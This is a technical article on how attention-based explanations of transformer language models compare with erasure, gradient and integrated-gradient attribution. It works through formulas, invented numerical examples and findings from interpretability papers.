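# Benchmarking attention-based explanations against perturbation and gradient attribution

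## What attention-based explanations claim and how they are tested

An attention-based explanation uses a neural network's attention weights to explain its output. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, these weights set how much information from each word of a text flows into the model's processing of another word. Every run of the model produces them, and they are easy to extract and display as a heat map over the text. Many researchers have interpreted these heat maps as a record of which words the model used. Experimenters can test this interpretation by comparing attention weights with other measures of importance on tasks where the right answer is known.

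### Tokens, layers and heads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Each block adds its result to the vector at each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which early layers pass information to later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token.

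An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position *i* as a weighted sum:

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j*, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices. The product $x_j W_V$ is the value vector of position *j*, and $W_O$ projects it back to the size of the residual stream. The attention weight $a_{ij}$ is the share that position *i* gives to the value vector of position *j*. The sum stops at *i* because a left-to-right model cannot use later tokens. In BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, the sum covers the whole text.

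The weights come from a separate calculation:

$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad q_i = x_i W_Q, \quad k_j = x_j W_K$$

Position *i* supplies a query vector, every position *j* supplies a key vector, and a large dot product between them gives a large weight. The constant *d* is the length of the list of numbers in a key. Softmax makes all the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. (Both formulas leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.)

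An attention head uses different matrices to determine where it reads and what information it takes from there, and the attention weight reflects only where it reads. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that a large weight on a vector close to zero therefore adds almost nothing to the sum. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.8 on a position whose projected vector has length 0.1, and 0.2 on a position whose projected vector has length 2. The contributions have lengths 0.08 and 0.4, so the second position contributes five times as much with a quarter of the weight, but a heat map of the weights would highlight the first.

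Models also differ in how many attention patterns they produce. The text classifiers in the early studies had a single attention layer, so they produced one set of weights per text. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads and produces 144 attention patterns for one prompt. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers of 24 heads and produces 672.

### Three claims about one sentence

Someone who shows an attention heat map may be claiming that an input token mattered for the output, that a head read from a particular position, or that a particular head mattered. Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false.

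Given the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", a model might continue with "are" rather than "is". The logit difference, the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", measures how strongly the model favors the plural verb.

A claim that the token "keys" mattered for the output is about the whole computation, across all layers and heads. An experimenter tests it without using attention weights, by replacing "keys" with "key" or masking it, running the model again, and checking whether the logit difference drops.

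The claim that a certain head, at the final position, read from "keys" is much narrower. The attention weight is direct evidence for it, since the weight is one of the two factors in what the head picked up. To check the claim properly, the experimenter multiplies the weight by the value vector, or sets that one weight to zero and measures how much the head's output changes. But a head can read from the position of "keys" without using the word "keys", because by the middle layers the residual stream at each position also holds information from earlier tokens. An early head may have copied the plural from "keys" to the position of "to", where a later head may then pick it up. The later head's heat map would highlight "to", erasure would identify "keys", and both would be correct.

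The remaining claim is that the head mattered for the choice of "are". An attention pattern gives almost no evidence about this, because the weights at each position sum to 1 whether the head determines the answer or has no effect on it. A suitable test is to run the model on "The key to the cabinet", save the head's output, insert it into the run on the original prompt and measure how much the logit difference changes. The head could account for the whole effect even with the same attention pattern on both prompts, if the singular and the plural differ only in the value vectors.

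Elhage and colleagues document a real case in which the information a head reads at a position comes partly from a different token. They studied small transformers, with at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks, and found what they call induction heads. When a text contains A followed by B, and A later comes up again, an induction head at the second A reads from B and raises the probability of B as the next token. Its attention pattern shows which token it is about to copy, but not how it found that token. The head finds B only because another head, one layer earlier, wrote into B's position the information that A came just before. The first A is therefore essential to the prediction, even though the induction head gives its weight to B.

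In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) concluded that people who use attention as an explanation usually want to find the input tokens most relevant to a prediction, whether or not they say so. Attention weights are only indirect evidence of this relevance. They point out that the weights describe one point in the computation, where each vector may already contain information from other inputs, whereas methods that score the input follow the whole path from input to output.

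### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can convince people without showing how the model reached its prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use plausibility for how convincing an explanation is and faithfulness for how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's prediction. They illustrate the difference with an invented system that explains answers by highlighting random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the answers that come with sensible-looking highlights, so they perform better with the system than without it. The highlights are often plausible, but they have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Mistaking plausibility for faithfulness could do real harm in court. In their view, the worst case may be a judge who sees a prediction that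 a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation.

The cabinet sentence is a smaller example. A model that produced "are" after every noun would complete it correctly. An explanation that highlighted "keys" would seem right to readers who know English grammar, but it would be wrong about that model, which would produce "are" whether the subject was singular or plural.

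Faithfulness is the harder of the two to measure, because nobody can observe a model's reasoning process and compare the explanation with it. Researchers use substitutes, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a definition that can be checked. It calls a set of scores faithful, relative to a given model and a given family of interventions, if the scores predict the measured effects of those interventions to within a set tolerance. It also requires that training prepared the model for the altered states the interventions create. This second condition is hard to meet because few models were trained on sentences with words removed, although BERT, which learned by filling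 in masked words, comes closer than most when the intervention is a mask.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation is an approximation and will always fail on some inputs, so a single counterexample proves little. They recommend assessing the degree of faithfulness by model, task and type of input.

### The dispute that began in 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, started the debate by studying recurrent text classifiers, networks that read a text word by word and then apply one attention layer. In their opening example, the attention on a hostile film review points to the word "waste". They constructed different weights that pointed to "was" instead, and the model gave the same verdict. Since the two words could not both be responsible, they argued, highlighting either one misleads. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied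 that weights constructed for one text at a time are not weights that any trained model would produce, and that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". The main disagreement is whether an explanation has to be the only one that fits. Wiegreffe and Pinter did accept that attention weights correlate weakly with other measures, and agreed that anyone looking for the one faithful account should hesitate to rely on attention. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, took an intermediate position, that attention is a noisy predictor of importance. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested, adding that most of the evidence came from classifiers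 rather than from models that generate text.

### Reference scores, and what a known answer adds

Researchers test attention-based scores by comparing them with three kinds of reference score. Erasure removes or masks an input token and measures the change in the output. Gradient methods estimate each token's contribution from the gradient of the output with respect to that token's embedding. Activation patching replaces an activation inside the model, such as the output of one attention head, with its value from a run on another input, and measures the change in the output.

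Perturbation and gradient attribution each depend on a choice the experimenter makes, and each can fail for reasons unrelated to attention. Neither is therefore a reliable ground truth for evaluating attention-based explanations.

Erasure may produce text unlike anything in the training data. Bastings and Filippova warn that the predicted probability may then drop because the input is unusual, not because an important word is missing. Removing one token at a time also misses words that provide redundant evidence. If a review calls a film "dreadful" and "unwatchable", deleting either word may change nothing, although the model used both.

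Gradients have a different weakness, called saturation. Where a function has levelled off, its slope is close to zero even if the input was decisive. Elhage and colleagues suggest that induction heads are a good test case. When such a head puts nearly all of its weight on B, small changes to B's key barely alter that weight, so a gradient method would assign little importance to the first A, the token that made the match possible. Integrated gradients are meant to reduce this problem by averaging the slopes along a path from a baseline input to the real one, but someone has to choose the baseline.

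The result of activation patching depends on which input supplies the replacement activations. Patching from "The key to the cabinet" into "The keys to the cabinet" measures a head's role in distinguishing singular from plural. Patching from a sentence about the weather would mix that effect with the effects of everything else that differs between the two texts.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) state in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods for scoring inputs, that every such method relies on assumptions. They also cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction (1 would mean identical rankings). A low correlation between attention and one reference score is therefore weak evidence against attention, unless the reference scores agree with each other on the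 same inputs.

Jain and Wallace wrote that they did not intend their gradient and erasure scores as ground truth. Bastings and Filippova considered the procedure circular, because anyone who judges attention by gradients already has the gradients and could use them as the explanation.

One solution is to use a benchmark with a known answer. In the cabinet sentence, English grammar makes "keys" the deciding word, and replacing it with "key" tests whether the model follows the grammar. Attention weights, erasure and gradients can then each be scored on whether they identify that word, for each task and model. These scores are close to the graded verdict that Jacovi and Goldberg wanted, but their warning about human labels still applies. Annotators who mark the words that justify an answer are recording what should have decided it, so agreement with their marks measures plausibility. It is evidence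 of faithfulness only if there is separate reason to think that the model relied on those words, which is why the benchmark needs the swap as well as the grammatical rule.

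## Computing scores from attention

Every attention-based score uses the weights $a_{ij}$. Some use only these weights, while others also use the value vectors, combine several layers, or include the gradient of a particular output.

A single invented attention head can show most of the differences. It attends from the last position of a text to four tokens: a start token, which many models place before every text, then "not", "good" and "film". Its projected value vectors have two coordinates. The first contributes to the logit for the verdict "positive", and the second affects something else.

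| Token | Attention weight | Projected value vector | Length of vector | Weight × length | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start token | 0.55 | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| not | 0.15 | (−3, 4) | 5 | 0.75 | −0.45 |
| good | 0.20 | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| film | 0.10 | (0, 4) | 4 | 0.40 | 0 |

### Raw weights

The raw score of token *j* is $a_{ij}$, so the start token comes first with 0.55 and "good" second with 0.20. A full transformer has many such numbers for the same token, so the experimenter has to choose a row, a layer and a way to handle the heads. The task usually determines the row. BERT-style classifiers predict from a special classification token at the start of the text, so people use that token's row. For a model that predicts the next word, they use the row of the last position.

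The choice of layer is less obvious. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, define raw attention as the last layer's attention pattern, and *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) still uses the last layer for its simplest score. *DEX-AR* (2026), which deals with models that generate text about images, averages over heads and then sums over all layers and all generated tokens. It also calls the result raw attention, so the term can refer to different calculations. Some studies show attention scores without specifying how they calculated them, including one of hospital discharge summaries and one of protein sequences described in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanation methods for models that combine several kinds of input.

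Averaging over heads loses information about specialised heads. One head with a weight of 0.9 and another with 0.1 average to 0.5, the same as two heads at 0.5 each. Picking a single head avoids this, but the experimenter must justify the choice without relying on the heat map, because in a model with 144 heads, at least one heat map will probably look sensible by chance.

### Norm-weighted attention

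Norm-weighted attention multiplies each weight by the length of the vector that it scales:

$$n_{ij} = \lVert a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O \rVert = a_{ij}\, \lVert x_j W_V W_O \rVert$$

In the example, this reverses much of the ranking. "Not" now scores highest at 0.75, followed by "good" at 0.60 and "film" at 0.40, while the start token drops from first place to last at 0.055.

For a layer with several heads, Kobayashi and colleagues add up the heads' vectors from token *j* and then measure the length of the sum. Measuring each head's vector separately and adding the lengths gives a different answer when the vectors point in different directions. If two heads produce (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the first method gives 0 and the second gives 2.

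To see how much the correction matters, Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages and recorded the weight and the vector length for every pair of positions in all 144 heads. Earlier work had found that BERT gives very large weights to its separator token, which marks the end of each paragraph, and had guessed that heads put weight there when no token has information useful to them. The vector lengths support that guess. On separator tokens, the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69, so heads that gave the separator more weight tended to take shorter vectors from it. The correlation was −0.34 for the classification token and −0.25 for commas and periods.

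For all other tokens, about nine tenths of the cases, the correlation was only −0.06. A heat map of attention weights over ordinary words therefore leaves out vector length, which varies independently, typically by about 22 percent around a head's average, but it does not systematically reverse which words look important. Part of the variation in length follows word frequency. Rarer words had longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), while the weights were almost unrelated to frequency (0.06).

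Models newer than BERT show the same offset at the first token, which is often an attention sink, meaning that it receives large weights but passes on little information. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) measured this in five open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. The first token's value vector had a median length between 0.05 and 0.30 times the typical length in the same head.

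A short value vector can still matter. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) shrank the first token's value vector step by step in layers 2 to 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, and the model's predictions of ordinary web text got steadily worse. They attribute this to the vector's direction, which is slightly opposed to that of the other tokens' vectors, so it cancels some of what a head collects from many small weights.

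A vector's length also doesn't show whether its token raises or lowers an output. In the example, "not" has the largest norm-weighted score but lowers the logit for "positive" by 0.45, while "good" raises it by 0.60. "Film" contributes nothing to this logit despite its score of 0.40, because its vector lies entirely along the other coordinate. The four contributions sum to 0.205.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone's own score, the contribution weight, adds direction by projecting each weighted vector onto the head's output $o_i$:

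$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot (a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O)}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2}$$

The contribution weights sum to 1 and can be negative. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token received 0.708 of the attention on average but only 0.142 of the contribution. The paper's table prints the same figures for the 3B model, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. For the 1B model, the figures are 0.632 and 0.243. For tokens after the first, the attention weight alone explained 45 percent of the variance in contribution weights, weight times length explained 58 percent, and weight times alignment explained 83 percent. If contribution to the output vector is the right target, norm-weighting (weight times length) leaves 42 percent of the variance unexplained.

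Whether the head's output is the right target depends on the question, because a token can account for most of that output without supporting the prediction being explained. The example head's output is (0.205, 1.0), which points almost entirely along the second coordinate. "Not" therefore gets the largest contribution weight, 0.49, and "good" gets 0.12, although "good" is the main reason the logit for "positive" is above zero.

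### Attention rollout and attention flow

All of these scores describe one layer, where each position already holds a mixture of several tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. They treat each weight as the proportion of information that one position takes from another. To account for the residual stream, which carries a position's old vector past the attention block, they mix the attention matrix half and half with the identity matrix. Then they multiply the layers together:

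$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \hat{A}^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

Here $\bar{A}^{(l)}$ is the attention matrix of layer *l* averaged over heads, and row *i* of $R$ contains the scores of all input tokens for position *i*.

In a two-layer, left-to-right model with two tokens, token 1 can only attend to itself. In this example, token 2 gives token 1 a weight of 0.8 in the first layer and 0.1 in the second. Averaging each attention matrix with the identity matrix halves these weights to 0.4 and 0.05, leaving token 2 with weights of 0.6 and 0.95 on itself. Information from token 1 can reach token 2's final vector by two paths. It can move to position 2 in the first layer and stay there, which contributes 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38, or stay at position 1 and move in the second layer, which contributes 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The rollout score of token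 1 is the sum, 0.43. The last layer's raw attention weight is only 0.10 because it leaves out attention in the first layer.

Mixing attention and the identity matrix equally has a large effect on this result. Without the identity matrix, token 1 would score 0.82. With nine parts identity to one part attention, it would score 0.09. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, object to the equal split for this reason and cite evidence that attention in BERT has a fairly small influence compared with the residual connection. If so, rollout overstates how much the tokens mix. Rollout also ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks.

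Rollout has a further problem with left-to-right models. The first token attends only to itself, so the share that rollout assigns to it never shrinks as layers are added. Suppose every later token gives the first token a weight of 0.7 in every layer, about the average in the Llama figures above. After five layers, rollout would assign the first token 1 − 0.65⁵ = 0.88 of the total. Abnar and Zuidema tested their method on models that read the whole text, and they warn that using it on left-to-right models favours early tokens without first normalising for how many tokens each position can attend to.

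Rollout can average the heads in every layer, or follow one head in the layer of interest and average the heads in the layers below it. The order of multiplication also matters: if rows are query positions, the last layer's matrix goes on the left. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* writes the product from the first layer to the last but still uses the classification token's row, which is a different calculation unless the paper numbers its layers from the top down.

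Attention flow, from the same paper by Abnar and Zuidema, uses the same mixed matrices but treats each entry as the capacity of a pipe. A token's score is the maximum flow from the position of interest down to that token. In the example, 0.05 can pass through position 1 and 0.4 through position 2, so token 1 scores 0.45. Token 2 scores 0.60, and the two scores sum to more than 1 because the method computes each flow separately. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of the text multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow. Chefer and colleagues considered flow too slow for large evaluations.

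### ALTI and information flow routes

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà kept rollout's multiplication across layers but replaced the attention matrix with a better measure of what each position receives. Their method is ALTI, short for Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions. It splits the output $y_i$ of an attention block into one vector $T_i(x_j)$ per position, including the residual connection and the rescaling by layer normalisation. It then asks how close each vector lies to the whole sum:

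$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_k) \rVert_1\right)}$$

The subscript 1 means that lengths are sums of absolute values. Ferrando et al. chose this over Euclidean length because a few coordinates in these models take very large values, and squaring would let them dominate. The resulting matrices replace the mixed attention matrices of rollout, so the experimenter no longer has to guess how much the residual connection contributes.

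In the one-head example, without the residual connection and layer normalisation, the sum is (0.205, 1.0) and its length by this measure is 1.205. "Film" contributes (0, 0.40), which is 0.805 from the sum, so its closeness is 1.205 − 0.805 = 0.40. The closeness is 0.15 for "not" and 0.055 for the start token. "Good" contributes (0.60, 0), which is 1.395 from the sum. This distance is greater than the sum's length, so the formula sets the score for "good" to zero. Scaled to sum to 1, the scores are 0.66 for "film", 0.25 for "not", 0.09 for the start token and 0 for "good".

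This outcome is strange, since "good" is the only word that noticeably raises the logit for "positive". It happens because "not" has cancelled most of the first coordinate, so a vector along that coordinate overshoots the sum. Using only two coordinates exaggerates the effect, but Cunningham and Muça Cirone make the related criticism that distance measures in general cannot distinguish a vector that reinforces the output from one that works against it.

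In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) use the same closeness measure to draw a graph instead of ranking the input. They start from the final vector at one position and calculate the importance of everything that was added to it. They keep the connections whose importance exceeds a threshold τ, move down to the vectors at the other end of those connections, and repeat until they reach the input. The graph has separate connections for each attention head, the residual stream and the feed-forward blocks, so it shows which heads carried information as well as which tokens it came from. All the scores come from one run of the model. For GPT-2 small, they used thresholds of 0.03 and 0.04 and checked the routes against circuits that other researchers had found by activation patching.

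The graph's size depends on the threshold, and the method does not specify how to set it. Feed-forward blocks also tend to look more important than heads, partly because the method divides the attention block into many small pieces and leaves the feed-forward block whole. Ferrando and Voita suggest that separate thresholds might help, but they did not try them.

### Scores that depend on the output

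None of the scores so far depends on which output is being explained. Suppose the example model also has a logit for "review", computed from the second coordinate. "Not" and "film" would then supply all of this logit and "good" none of it, yet the raw weights, norm-weighted attention, rollout, flow and ALTI would be the same as for "positive". An information flow graph depends on its starting position, but from a given position it is the same whether the output being explained is "are" or "is".

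Multiplying attention by its gradient makes the score specific to one output:

$$g_{ij} = a_{ij} \cdot \frac{\partial\, \text{logit}}{\partial a_{ij}}$$

The gradient measures how much the logit would change if the weight changed slightly and nothing else did. In the example, the gradients are 0.1, −3, 3 and 0, the first coordinates of the value vectors. Multiplying them by the weights gives 0.055, −0.45, 0.60 and 0, the contributions in the last column of the table. For "review" the scores would be 0, 0.60, 0 and 0.40. The scores match the contributions exactly only because this head writes directly to the logit. In a deep network, the gradient also accounts for what later layers do with the head's output, using a linear approximation. It also treats each weight as free to change alone, although softmax would force the other weights to adjust.

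Chefer and colleagues set negative products to zero, average over heads and then accumulate the result across layers:

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \max\left(0,\ \nabla A_h \odot A_h\right), \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A} R$$

Here $\nabla A_h$ is the gradient of the chosen output with respect to head *h*'s attention matrix, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, *H* is the number of heads, and $R$ starts as the identity matrix. The order of clipping and averaging matters. If a token scores +0.6 in one head and −0.6 in another, clipping first gives an average of 0.3, but averaging first gives 0.

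Clipping also removes the sign, so in the example "not" would score zero and the heat map would highlight "good" without showing that another word worked against it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, argue that an explanation should distinguish words that support a prediction from words that suppress it. The unclipped product can make this distinction, but raw weights and norm-weighted attention cannot because they are never negative.

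Several variants are in use, and they differ mainly in where they take the gradient. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* multiplies weights by gradients in the last layer only. Grad-SAM, described in *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025), sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying, which gives the same products as clipping afterwards because attention weights are never negative. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes Grad-ELLM for left-to-right models. This method takes the gradient with respect to the attention block's output vector and combines it with the value vectors and a weight for each token. The user still has to select the layers.

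ALTI-Logit (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023, *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*) depends on the output but does not use gradients. At every layer, it takes the dot product of the vector the final position takes from position *j* and the output token's column in the matrix that turns vectors into logits. This gives a signed number of logits per position, and for a single head it again reproduces the last column of the table. ALTI's mixing matrices then divide each position's number among the input tokens. In the paper's example, a model completes "Once upon a" with "time", and two positions contribute 10 and 4 logits. The token "upon" accounts for half of the vector at the first position and a quarter of the vector at the second, so it receives 5 + 1 = 6 logits.

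The method can also explain a logit difference, by subtracting a token's score for one answer from its score for the other. On "The keys to the cabinet", a word that raises "are" and "is" equally would then score zero, although it would score highly for "are" alone. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) adapted ALTI-Logit to the Llama family, which uses a different form of layer normalisation and lets groups of heads share keys and values. In both versions, the token scores do not add up to the whole logit, because the feed-forward blocks also contribute to it and the method does not divide their contribution among the input tokens.

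## Computing erasure and gradient scores

Erasure and gradients also give reference scores for the one-head example. Its tokens are the start token, "not", "good" and "film", with weights of 0.55, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.10, and its logit for "positive" is 0.205.

### Erasure

The experimenter runs the model on the full text and records the output $f(x)$, then removes one token, runs the model again and subtracts:

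$$E_j = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus j})$$

A positive score means that the output fell without token *j*, so the token supported it.

There are several ways to remove a token. Deleting it moves every later token one position earlier. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) keep the positions and use the attention mask to stop other positions from attending to the token. With BERT, the experimenter can replace the token with the mask token, or substitute a real word. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, describes a method called ReAGent that chooses plausible alternatives, for example with a model trained to fill in blanks. Substituting a real word keeps the text natural, but it measures the difference between two words rather than the effect of having the word at all.

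In the example, pre-softmax scores $z_j$ of 1.70, 0.41, 0.69 and 0 would produce the four weights. Deleting a token removes its score from the softmax, so the other weights grow proportionally to sum to 1. Without "good", the remaining contributions sum to −0.395. Dividing by the remaining weight of 0.80 gives a logit of −0.494, which is 0.699 below the original.

| Token | Logit after deletion | Erasure score | Contribution with attention fixed |
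|---|---|---|---|
| start token | 0.333 | −0.128 | 0.055 |
| not | 0.771 | −0.566 | −0.45 |
| good | −0.494 | 0.699 | 0.60 |
| film | 0.228 | −0.023 | 0 |

The start token is the odd one. With attention fixed, it adds 0.055 to the logit, so setting its value vector to zero would hardly matter. Deleting it raises the logit by 63 percent. The start token holds more than half of the weight and contributes almost nothing with it, which dilutes the other three tokens. Without it, their weights grow by a factor of 2.2, and so does their combined contribution, from 0.150 to 0.333. "Film" has a small effect for the same reason, although its own contribution is zero. For a single head, the erasure score has a short formula, where $v_j$ is the first coordinate of the token's projected value vector:

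$$E_j = \frac{a_j}{1 - a_j}\,\bigl(v_j - f(x)\bigr)$$

A token therefore gets a positive score only if its value is above the head's weighted average before deletion. The start token's value of 0.1 is below the average of 0.205, so its score is negative. In a full transformer, the formula is no longer exact, because deleting a token also changes the queries, keys and values in later layers.

Erasure scores need not sum to the model's output. The four scores in the table sum to −0.018, although the logit is 0.205. You et al. give a starker example, the product of 2, 3 and 4. Setting any one factor to zero reduces the output from 24 to 0, so each factor scores 24 and the scores sum to 72.

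Redundant words produce the opposite error. Suppose a classifier's output is min(1, $x_1 + x_2$), where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 if two damning words are present and 0 if not. With both words in the review, deleting either one leaves the output at 1, so both score zero. Deleting them together would reveal the effect, but a text of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs. (Models have similar redundancy inside them, where later heads can compensate for a head that an experimenter has removed, an effect called self-repair.)

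The experimenter must also choose which output to record. Lowering a token's logit by 2 reduces its probability by 0.38 if that probability was 0.5, but by only 0.006 if it was 0.999. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses the logit for its gradient methods and the probability for erasure. Differences between the two sets of scores could therefore come from the choice of output as well as from the method.

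Some methods erase a token only partly, such as AtMan, which *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) includes in its comparisons. AtMan leaves the input unchanged and multiplies the token's pre-softmax scores by 1 − *p*, where the user tunes *p*. Even *p* = 1 doesn't remove the token, because a score of zero still gets a positive weight after the softmax. In the example, *p* = 1 would lower the start token's weight from 0.55 to 0.18.

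### The gradient and gradient × input

A backward pass goes through the network in reverse and computes how fast one output changes with every number that fed into it. The plain gradient score is the size of this rate of change for a token's embedding, and gradient × input multiplies the rate by the embedding itself:

$$G_j = \lVert \nabla_{x_j} f(x) \rVert, \qquad GI_j = x_j \cdot \nabla_{x_j} f(x)$$

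Both gradient methods need one forward and one backward pass, however long the text is. For the plain gradient, the experimenter also has to choose how to measure its size. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* uses either the sum of absolute values or the sum of squares, because token scores then add up to a phrase score.

If the attention weights in the example stay fixed, the gradient of the logit with respect to the first coordinate of each token's value vector is that token's attention weight. This is 0.55 for the start token and 0.15, 0.20 and 0.10 for the others, so the plain gradient ranks the start token first, as a heat map would. Multiplying the gradients by the value vectors gives 0.055, −0.45, 0.60 and 0, which are exactly the signed contributions.

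A normal backward pass also differentiates through the softmax instead of keeping the attention weights fixed. The derivative of the logit with respect to $z_j$ is $a_j(v_j - f(x))$. For the start token this is −0.058, negative like its erasure score. Whether a gradient method counts the start token for or against "positive" therefore depends largely on whether it includes the gradient through the softmax.

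The example with the two damning words shows saturation. The function is flat at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, so both methods give each word a score of zero, as erasure did.

Gradients in deep networks are also noisy, because they can change sharply between nearly identical inputs. Achtibat and colleagues tested how this affects attribution in LLaMA 2 7B. They replaced tokens in order of score, once starting with the most important and once with the least important, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. Gradient × input scored 0.12 on film reviews and 0.18 on Wikipedia text, only slightly better than random scores, at −0.01 and −0.07.

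Layer normalisation causes a separate failure in gradient-times-input scores. Doubling a vector leaves its normalised version almost unchanged, so the products of gradient and input across a normalisation layer sum to nearly zero, even when the layer passes on all the information the model needs.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which take a straight path from the baseline $x'$ to the real input and multiply the average gradient along it by the distance:

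$$IG_j = (x_j - x'_j) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_j} f\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)\, d\alpha$$

The dot product sums over the coordinates of the embedding, so each token gets one signed number. These numbers satisfy completeness, which means that they add up to the difference between the two outputs:

$$\sum_j IG_j = f(x) - f(x')$$

For the damning words, the slope along the path from a baseline of (0, 0) is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so each word scores 0.5 and the scores sum to 1, as they should. In the one-head example with attention fixed, the slope is constant along the path from zero, so integrated gradients again give the signed contributions, which sum to 0.205.

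A computer approximates the integral with a sum over *m* steps, each requiring a forward and a backward pass. Five steps would evaluate the damning words' gradients at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 of the way from the baseline to the input. The slope is 1 at only two of these points, so each word would score 0.4 and the total would be 0.8. The error is the difference between this total and $f(x) - f(x')$, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to add steps until the two values roughly agree. They found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5 percent in most of their networks, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model.

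Completeness doesn't determine how to divide credit among tokens that matter only jointly. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min($x_1$, $x_2$) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, while a method that averages over all orders of adding the inputs assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the two results "somewhat subjective". Erasure would give each input a score of 1.

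### Choosing a baseline for a language model

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline of all-zero embeddings. They acknowledged that this is not a valid input, but argued that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector can represent a word with no importance. Other common baselines are the embedding of a padding or mask token, the average embedding, and unrelated text. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compares zero, mask, padding and average baselines on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. It also describes a sequential version of integrated gradients that masks one word at a time and leaves the rest of the sentence in place. This keeps the path closer to ordinary text but needs a separate path for every word.

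The choice of baseline also affects the scores of special tokens. The RoBERTa study keeps the classification, separator and padding tokens in every baseline so that their scores stay at zero, and Sundararajan and colleagues keep the start and end markers for their translation model. The factor $x_j - x'_j$ is then zero for those tokens, however the model uses them. Comparing these scores with raw attention on a start token will therefore show a large disagreement that the baseline guarantees.

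Recent work on larger models mostly concerns the points between baseline and input, since no word has an embedding 30 percent of the way from zero to "film". *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) tests integrated gradients from a zero baseline on a large language model and finds that early tokens get far too much credit, which hides "Columbia", the word that decides the example. Inputs near the baseline are unlike those the model was trained on, and the gradients there are large, so this part of the path dominates the average. The paper concludes that integrated gradients performs poorly for large language models, though for these models it compares the method with its own score on one example.

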